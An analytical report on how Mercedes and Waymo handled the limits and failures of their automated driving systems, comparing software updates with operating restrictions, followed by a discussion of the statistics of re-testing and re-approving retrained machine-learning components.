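Mercedes-Benz took almost the opposite approach with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that German authorities approved at the end of 2021. Drivers could watch a film while it was active, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes, but it kept the domain very small. According to Génération-NT's *Mercedes-Benz suspend sa conduite autonome de niveau 3 sur la Classe S*, the system required daylight, good weather, another vehicle ahead and a precisely mapped stretch of motorway. In the United States, the top speed was 40 mph (64 km/h), so drivers could use it mainly in traffic jams.

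These limits suit a driver who isn't watching the road. According to EVMagz, drivers had ten seconds to take over after a request, and a car at 64 km/h covers 178 m in that time. The system can easily give that much warning before a mapped stretch of road ends, because the map shows where that is. Fog is harder to predict, so it makes sense to allow the system only in good weather.

Mercedes widened the operating domain in steps. It brought Drive Pilot to Nevada and California in 2023. It later raised the top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, at which a car travels 264 m in ten seconds. WardsAuto reported that the company was working on a version for up to 81 mph (130 km/h), at which a car would travel 361 m in the same time.

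The wider domain was still too narrow for most buyers. Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year in the United States and between 5,000 and 9,000 euros as an option in Germany. Suppose a customer drives 400 hours a year, 30% of them on mapped motorways. If traffic is slow enough for 20% of that time, there is daylight for 70% and the weather is good for 80%, the system is available for 400 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 13.4 hours. At the American price, that is about $186 an hour. Raising the system's speed limit to cover 60% of the motorway time would reduce this to $62. These shares are invented, and the calculation treats them as independent, but it shows how quickly several modest restrictions reduce the hours in which the system can be used.

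Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot on the revised S-Class, presented in January 2026, or on the revised EQS, its electric counterpart. Spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system with too little benefit for customers. The narrow domain was only one reason. Génération-NT also mentions slow, expensive approval in each country, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that supply of the system's lidar, a laser sensor, had ended.

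In November 2026, Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that the company now planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Mercedes had at first seemed to be only pausing Level 3, since its chief executive, Ola Källenius, expected its supervised and Level 3 systems to converge within two to three years.

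The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, works in cities as well as on motorways and can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights. In the new S-Class it uses up to ten cameras and five radars, so it has a second type of sensor for fog and glare. But it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road again.

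## Waymo robotaxis, 2025 to 2026: changing the software or restricting where it drives

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless Level 4 taxis. With no driver to take over in a difficult situation, the company has to change the software or keep the cars away from such situations. It tried both between August 2025 and November 2026, after its cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes.

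Waymo owns all its cars, so it can apply either remedy to the whole fleet remotely. It can install new software, and it can remove a street, a city or a type of weather from the operational design domain (ODD) within hours.

The best public record of these decisions is the recall reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. The cars don't have to visit a workshop or stop driving. The notice may come long after the repair, so the recall date is a poor measure of how fast the company acted, and the chronology inside each report is more useful. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems because of software older than a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the recall to low-speed collisions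 with gates and telephone poles. It also mentions a 2024 recall of 444 cars, after two of them hit the same badly towed vehicle.

### A new release and an old feature

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a separate feature to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

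On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a release that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes indicated that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was blocking a priority vehicle. The older feature then took effect, and the robotaxi drove on while the bus was still flashing its lights.

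This was a regression, and it was hard to test for because the fault lay in the combination. The new predictions may even have been more accurate overall, so a team that only compared each prediction with what the other vehicle then did could have approved them.

The report does not show whether Waymo retrained a network. A method for predicting intentions is probably learned from data, but the release might have changed only the code around the model. According to the description of the remedy, the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying put for a school bus. Waymo could have made that change with a line of conventional code or a new training run.

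The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such cases. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, so the last car got the fix 56 days after the first known case. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

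Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all from before the update was complete. But Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin, Texas, by 1 December, the school district there told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Atlanta's schools had reported another six cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). The Atlanta count starts in May, so some of those cases may predate the August release. The cars were probably passing buses for more than one reason.

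### Austin asks Waymo to stop at school hours

In Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five violations came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet.

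The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. That is 8 hours and 10 minutes per school day, or about 24% of the hours in a week with five school days. Those hours include both rush hours, so Waymo would probably have lost a larger share of its rides.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo four days later whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. It had not, and the district told CBS News that the company refused to do so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models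 after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025), but KSAT quotes no figures to support this.

Both positions were partly reasonable. Waymo had found a specific cause and removed it, and a ban during school hours would have cancelled thousands of journeys that never came near a bus. The district could check the fix only by waiting for the next violation, and it had already received one premature reassurance. But no developer can guarantee that a driving system will never break a law, so Waymo could not have met the district's condition for ending the ban.

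Waymo could in principle have used a narrower restriction, keeping its cars off school bus routes for the few minutes when a bus was due. School buses run on known streets to a timetable that the district could have shared. The restriction would have required some detours.

### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of the road. The software then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop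 arms.

The November update had changed the car's priorities, but this car drove on because a human assistant had given it incorrect information. The preliminary report does not explain the assistant's error.

A better rule for such answers might have helped. A car that waits too long for a bus loses a few seconds, but one that leaves too early could kill a child, so a single "No" is a weak reason to drive on. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree, but both would see the same pictures, perhaps with the same glare or hidden sign, and might make the same mistake.

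Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it. This somewhat supports Peña's comparison with human drivers, though one stop isn't enough to establish a rate.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was inadequate or other faults caused the incidents. The NTSB's investigation also appeared to still be open.

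Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, but at the autumn 2025 rate, its roughly 20 weeks of term would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone. If the district has kept recording violations as before, the cars must have improved considerably. But the improvement came some months after the November update, so a later change probably caused much of it.

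### Floods: a restriction on the same day

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove it into the water. The flood swept the car into a creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

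Waymo restricted its cars the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed their "approved scope of operation", or ODD, to exclude times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. It did this through weather controls and map changes. The recall covered all 3,791 driverless vehicles, and Waymo described the restriction as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

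Waymo could restrict where its cars drove within hours because it didn't have to find the cause first. The field for the cause in the report is blank. The Next Web attributes the accident to the lack of a rule telling the car to stop for water in its path. This is plausible, since the software had detected the water and the car slowed down. If so, retraining the network on more photographs of floods would not have prevented this accident.

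### When the flood comes before the warning

On 20 May, 30 days into the restriction, a downpour hit Atlanta, where debris had clogged the storm drains, and an empty Waymo got stuck in the water. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of the company's own triggers had taken effect. The measure that failed was a restriction on where and when the cars could drive, although The Next Web describes it as a software patch.

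Other cars had trouble that day too, including one carrying a journalist, Rachael Knudsen. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her car got stuck three times and that a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. First it pulled over into a flooded car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. Then it drove into a flooded street at normal speed. Under a bridge it took the lane with more water, although cars were getting through in the other one. In San Antonio the software had at least detected the water and slowed the car down, but in Atlanta it apparently failed to recognise how bad some of the flooding was. More training data could help it judge the severity of flooding.

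A restriction that depends on warnings protects a car only if the warning comes early enough. In Atlanta, the flooding began before the warning came. Even an early warning may not give a car enough time. If a car needs 20 minutes to finish its ride and park somewhere safe, an hour's notice is enough, but ten minutes' notice leaves it on the road for the first ten minutes of flooding.

Waymo says it uses forecasts and live weather as well as official alerts. It could pause service based on forecasts alone, but then it would pause more often for floods that never come. If it paused each time a reliable forecast put the chance of flash floods at 20%, four in five pauses would be unnecessary. Weather data also can't help with floods that weather doesn't cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst water main and got no answer.

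Waymo can mark on its maps the underpasses and creek crossings that usually flood and avoid them in any rain, without waiting for an alert. But the maps would not include a street that floods for the first time because of a blocked drain.

After the Atlanta storm, Waymo paused its service there and in Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Service resumed within days in some cities. In San Antonio it resumed in September, five months after the accident, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By then Waymo had made its alerts react faster to changing weather and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route.

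Those updates may be all or part of the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appeared to be public by early December.

Waymo still relies on restricting its service. In mid-November, several of its cars stalled in heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it halted service there for a day. It paused again on 23 November, before expected storms and after several days of talks with the mayor, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). If the stalled cars had stopped because of water ahead, the new software may have done what the old software failed to do in April. But a stationary taxi can block a fire engine, and Waymo said it paused the second time partly to keep roads clear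 for emergency crews.

The length of a pause is a poor measure of the service lost. San Antonio had a few dozen cars, while San Francisco had hundreds. If the fleets had 40 and 800 cars, a five-month pause in San Antonio would remove about 6,000 car-days of service, as much as a pause of seven and a half days in San Francisco.

### Freeway closures: restrict, update and resume

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025. The first recorded problems were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

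Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active construction work. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said that his car sped up among the construction signs with police in the distance (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and soon stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

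The number of cars involved on single days is not surprising, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, whereas human drivers would react in different ways. The same was true of the fixed networks described earlier. But if Waymo detects the first car's error quickly, it can close that ramp or lane to all the others.

Waymo attributes the May cases to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two causes need different remedies. More pictures of cones could help the software recognise construction zones, but they would not stop a car from swerving into a closed lane it had correctly identified. The report doesn't include the number of cases with each cause.

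The new software addressed both. It recognized construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The report doesn't mention whether Waymo retrained a network to achieve this. Better recognition would normally require retraining, but changing priorities might not.

Waymo also gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that has entered a construction zone. The lower speed makes this help more useful, because the car travels less far while an assistant looks at the images and responds.

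Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that riders got freeway service back only from 30 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo may have driven without passengers in the five weeks between, but it doesn't explain the gap in its report.

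### Closed lanes again, and a hidden police officer

On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The police were conducting what Californians call a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass and workers ahead have time to clear debris or deal with an accident.

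California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and pointed out that the new incidents came after the spring's corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the filings, numbered 26E086 and 26E087, each cover 4,488 vehicles. Neither article mentions retraining.

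Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. It lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. Waymo is still working on a software remedy, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

These 11 incidents in 40 days are similar in frequency to the 13 within 38 days in the report on the spring. But Waymo had expanded its service area in August, and its cars may have been driving far more miles on freeways. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software made such errors rarer.

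Recall 26E087 concerns how Waymo's cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at a junction because an officer had signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Each image may have been easy to interpret, but the software stopped following the officer's signal once the officer was out of view. Training it on more photographs of police officers would be unlikely to fix that problem.

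Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Neither account mentions any restriction in the meantime. Designing one would have been difficult because officers direct traffic wherever a signal fails or an accident happens.

### How the remedies compare

| | School buses | Floods | Freeway closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | Software, 44 to 56 days after the first known case | Restriction, the same day | Restriction, one day after the May cases |
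| New software | The same update, with later changes likely | By September, five months after the accident | 29 to 42 days after the May cases |
| Service lost | None | From one day to five months, depending on the city | Freeway driving for 37 days, and again from November |
| Could Waymo locate the danger? | Roughly, from school hours and bus routes | By region, but often not by street or in time | Planned works yes, police operations no |
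| Did the measure hold? | No, violations continued in 2026 | No, a car was stuck 30 days later | The software did not; leaving the freeways did |

The restrictions came within a day or so, but the software changes took weeks or months because engineers have to find a cause before they can repair it. In Austin, the cars had a fault from 22 September to 5 November that Waymo had not yet repaired, and no restriction kept them away from school buses. The company knew the cause by the end of October at the latest, so it could have restricted the cars for the last few days before the update, even if it rejected the longer ban that the district later demanded.

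Restricting where cars drive also prevents failures whose causes nobody has found, because a car that isn't near a school bus can't pass it for any reason. Some cars passed school buses because of a faulty priority and others because an assistant made a mistake, and an update for the first problem did not fix the second. Software fixes tend to cover the version of a problem that engineers have already seen. For example, the June update dealt with construction zones, but in November a car tried to drive around a traffic break.

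This advantage depends on how Waymo enforces the restriction. A ban on all freeways needs only a map, and it has worked whenever Waymo applied it in full. A ban on driving during floods also needs a timely warning. For planned roadworks, Waymo could in principle use the authorities' lists of closures, but the lists would have to be complete and match where the cones actually are.

Restricting where the cars drive also leaves Waymo with less data for training and testing an eventual remedy, because cars that stay off freeways record no new examples of freeway construction. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. These tests still provide data, with a person in the car who can take over, which the robotaxis lack. But a small number of test cars will encounter rare events such as traffic breaks much less often than a fleet of thousands.

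### Does a good crash record outweigh a known weakness?

When regulators and Austin's school district criticised Waymo over school buses, the company pointed to its overall record. It claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

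The argument against restricting where Waymo drives is that people who can't get a robotaxi will often travel in a car with a human driver. If human drivers crash ten times as often, taking the robotaxis away may cause more injuries than it prevents.

However, an average over all driving can hide a serious weakness, as a total trust score can. Suppose human drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles in all conditions and Waymo has 0.9, and 0.1% of Waymo's miles are near stopped school buses. If Waymo's rate there were 100, ten times the human rate, those miles would contribute only 0.1 of the 0.9, and Waymo could still truthfully claim 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

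The same figures can be used to test Austin's demand, assuming that 1% of miles during school hours are near stopped buses, Waymo's rate elsewhere is 0.8, and human drivers replace every mile Waymo gives up.

| Policy during school hours | Serious crashes per 100 million miles | Waymo service kept |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.79 | 100% |
| No Waymo driving at all | 10 | 0% |
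| Waymo avoids stopped school buses | 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 | 99% |

On these invented figures, the ban that the district wanted would have caused more than five times as many crashes as no ban, even though the robotaxis were ten times worse than human drivers around buses. They would have to be about 92 times worse before the ban reduced total crashes. But having them avoid only the buses would halve crashes with almost no loss of service. Waymo's record is therefore a strong reason to reject a broad ban, but gives little reason to reject a narrow restriction.

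The calculation favours Waymo in some respects. It assumes that all passengers would otherwise travel by car, though some would take a bus or stay at home. It also counts all serious crashes equally, while many people would accept more collisions between adults in cars to prevent the death of a child at a bus stop. The children gain little from the robotaxi service and have no say in whether it runs.

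Waymo also emphasised that none of its cars had hit anyone while passing a school bus, but this is limited evidence because there were so few cases. Even if none of the first 26 reported violations led to a collision, the risk of a collision per violation could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The true risk is probably far lower, because the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally while the cars drove past.

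On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which is investigating. No school bus was involved. A ban during school hours would have kept the Waymo off the road, but a human driver in its place might have hit the child harder.

The overall record is less relevant to freeways, because Waymo had been carrying passengers on California's freeways for only a few weeks when it cited the 91% figure. Most of that record came from ordinary streets, in a narrower ODD. A freeway ban also moves journeys onto those streets, where trips take longer and cars meet more pedestrians and junctions. Judging whether the DMV's ban reduces harm requires Waymo's crash rate per freeway mile, the human rate on the same roads, and both rates on the streets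 that the cars now use instead.

For school buses, the most useful comparison would be between the shares of encounters in which Waymos and human drivers pass illegally on the same routes. Waymo's safety board reviewed human violation rates on 2 December 2025 and still went ahead with the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates. In May 2026 the company took its cars off freeways although its overall record was still good. In Austin, Waymo probably kept driving more because it believed it had already fixed the fault than because of its crash record.

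## What must be tested and approved again after each change

Waymo's crash record comes from many versions of its software, but only the miles driven by the current version are direct evidence of how that version behaves. Any company that changes an AI component has this problem. The amount of testing it must repeat depends on what it changed and how rare failures have to be.

### How many hours without a failure

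Suppose a component has run for n independent hours without failing. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn). This chance drops to 5% when λn is about 3, and higher failure rates make a clean record even less likely. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

λ < 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 300 operations can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If the component fails once during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

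Showing a rate below one failure per million hours therefore takes three million hours without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the four safety integrity levels (SILs), whose limits match the railway limits that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 12 hours a day.

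| Level | Failure rate must be below | Clean hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 25 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 250 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 7 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 68 years |

On the Copenhagen metro, door control is SIL 3 and speed control is SIL 4. If the fleet in the table received a retrained model every three months, its record could support only SIL 1 before the next model arrived.

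Aviation has stricter limits still. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that a catastrophic failure may occur at most once per billion flight hours, and that showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure. For software, Western regulators don't require this and instead accept evidence that the developers followed good practice, but machine learning undermines many of the established methods for checking software. Formal verification can help where it is feasible, as for the ACAS Xu networks, because engineers can rerun the tools on a new network instead of accumulating flight hours.

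Ladkin and Littlewood say the rule applies only if the inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the record, not merely a similar one. In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will keep failing despite its clean record.

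The operator must also detect every failure. If its logs record only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Tesla's trouble finding crashes in its own data would therefore weaken any claim based on a lack of recorded crashes.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) advises assessors to consider whether successful tests are correlated. A thousand shuttles that pass the same sign in the same light provide little more evidence than one, because they all run the same network.

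### What each change does to the record

| Change | Evidence that still counts | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the domain | Tests and hours from inside the smaller domain | Boundary, monitor, fallback and any shift in the mix of conditions |
| Retraining | Requirements and unused test data, but not the old model's results | All performance and robustness tests, a search for regressions, and tests with the monitors |
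| Adding test data only | The whole record, unless the new results contradict it | Checks that the data are correct and representative |
| Adding a monitor | The record of the unchanged model | The monitor's misses and false alarms in that system |

Restricting the operating domain preserves the most useful evidence. Suppose a fleet has logged three million hours, 5% of them in heavy rain, and its sign detector has failed five times, always in heavy rain. If the operator stops using the detector in heavy rain, 2.85 million hours without a failure remain. Those hours support a claim of at most about 1.05 failures per million hours, without any new driving. The logs must include the weather so that engineers can separate the hours in heavy rain from the rest.

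Engineers also need a good reason for where they draw the boundary. If rain made no difference, the chance that all five failures would fall in the rainy 5% of hours would be about one in three million, so rain is clearly a cause. But suppose the failures had happened by chance on five different streets, and the operator excluded those streets. The remaining record would be just as clean, because the operator had removed every failure, but further testing would show that the detector was no safer on the other streets.

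A restriction can also change the conditions inside the remaining domain. When Waymo stops using freeways, its cars drive more on ordinary streets, perhaps at different times or on different routes. The hours already driven on those streets are still useful, but engineers have to reweight them to match the new mix of conditions.

Retraining produces a new model, so strictly speaking its record starts at zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this view, and says that reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough to justify doing so.

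Adding test data does not change the existing record, but it can overturn an earlier claim by revealing a weakness the old test set missed. If the developers then retrain on the new data, they need different data for the final test.

### Restriction needs evidence of its own

Restricting the operating domain still requires testing, even though it leaves the model unchanged. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle without a human driver has to enforce its own operational limits. Its developers therefore have to show that it recognises those limits and responds safely.

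The shuttle example from the start gives an idea of how much testing a new monitor needs. The shuttle's detector fails 100 times per million hours in heavy rain, which makes up 5% of its operating time. For missed rain to add no more than 0.1 failures per million hours overall, the monitor may miss at most 2% of the heavy rain. By the 3/n rule, the developers can show this by testing the monitor in 150 separate showers, provided it detects all of them.

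The fallback is harder to test. In that example, restriction was as safe as retraining if the remote driver missed about 14 signs per million hours. Showing that the driver misses no more than that takes about 214,000 hours of remote driving in rain without a miss, which a fleet of 1,000 shuttles would need almost a year to collect. The same fleet would need about 500 days to show that a retrained network fails fewer than ten times per million rainy hours. Restriction therefore saves much less testing than it seems to, unless the fallback already has a track record, as radiologists who read X-rays unaided do.

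Engineers also need to record the type of each monitor failure, not just the total. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat a monitor as a classifier that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In their example log, the monitor makes each mistake twice in 50,000 decisions. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

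Classifying the decisions is difficult too. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, which may be wrong.

Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Retraining the model therefore also affects the monitor's record. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 90. The retrained model makes only 50, but they are of a different kind and the monitor catches only half of them. Undetected errors rise from 10 to 25, even though the monitor has not changed.

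### How much confidence can carry over

If the old version worked well for years, ignoring that record after every retraining seems wasteful. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have calculated how much of the earlier confidence an assessor can keep. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend and then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test record.

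Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an old system whose probability of failure, p, is known exactly. If the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, the highest expected probability of failure for the new system, before any tests, is

1 − c(1 − p)

With p at one in 10,000 and c at 90%, this is about 10%. The old system's excellent record hardly affects the result, because the assessor has not said how bad the new system might be in the other 10% of cases, and it might fail every time. Even one successful test would rule that out.

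Even when engineers are certain that the new system is better, reusing the old system's estimate can make predictions too optimistic, as Littlewood and colleagues prove. In an invented example, the old system fails on either 0.1% or 10% of journeys, with equal probability. The new system also fails on 0.1% in the first case, but on only 1% in the second. It then completes 100 journeys without a failure.

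The correct expected failure rate is about 0.36%, which allows for the possibility that the system fails on 1% of journeys. Such a system would complete 100 journeys without failing more than a third of the time. An assessor who reuses the old estimate will conclude that the rate is almost certainly 0.1%, because a system that failed on 10% of journeys would hardly ever complete 100 without failing.

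Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, get stronger results from a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new system is no worse than the old one however safe the old one really is. If the old system has a very long clean record and the new one has completed n journeys without a failure, the confidence that the new one meets its target is at least

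φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the highest acceptable probability of failure per journey, and ε is a lower failure probability, which the assessor already believes each system probably achieves. The table gives the number of failure-free journeys needed for 95% confidence if p is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 10,000.

| What the assessor starts with | Clean journeys with the new system |
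|---|---|
| Nothing (the 3/n rule) | 3,000 |
| 80% confidence that the new system achieves ε | 1,730 |
| 90% confidence in unconditional improvement, and a very long clean record for the old system | 830 |

Before the new system's first journey, the formula gives exactly φ, the assessor's confidence in the improvement. However long the old system's record is, it cannot by itself raise confidence in the new system above φ.

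If engineers believe only that the new system is probably no worse than the old one, further evidence that the old system is safe can lower their confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues analyse an example from *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) in which confidence in the new system starts to fall once the old one has handled about 500 million demands without a failure. The safer the old system turns out to be, the harder it is to match, so the new one may be worse.

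A claim of unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when the change adds an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. The monitor must also not cause new accidents, for example by braking needlessly in traffic.

Retraining fits the assumption much less well, because a retrained network can fail where the old one worked. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a change intended to improve performance doesn't necessarily improve safety. An assessor could still estimate φ from how often earlier retrainings made safety worse, but the company would need a long, honest record of updates.

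Changing the conditions is simpler than changing the model. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and now drives there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle will be no less safe. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. If the logs identify the difficult scenarios, the operator may do better by counting the ordinary winter scenarios directly, as with the dry hours above.

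Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest claim, about a limited period of future operation. An operator starts with a few vehicles and uses their failure-free record to justify running more. In a rough version based on the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours without a failure imply at most about a 10% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. Ten shuttles running 12 hours a day take about eight days to cover those 1,000 hours, while 100 shuttles take less than one day. The same caution makes sense after retraining, when the operator can try the new model on part of the fleet first.

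Prior confidence in a system can reduce the testing it needs but seldom eliminates it. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than average US drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than one death per 100 million miles would still need 69 million death-free miles.

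### Better on average, worse on some cases

A model's average error can hide changes in both directions:

new error = old error + newly wrong cases − newly right cases

Researchers call a newly wrong case a negative flip, or regression. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how common these are on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They trained the same network twice on the same photographs. The error rate hardly changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all the test images, the second version was wrong where the first had been right.

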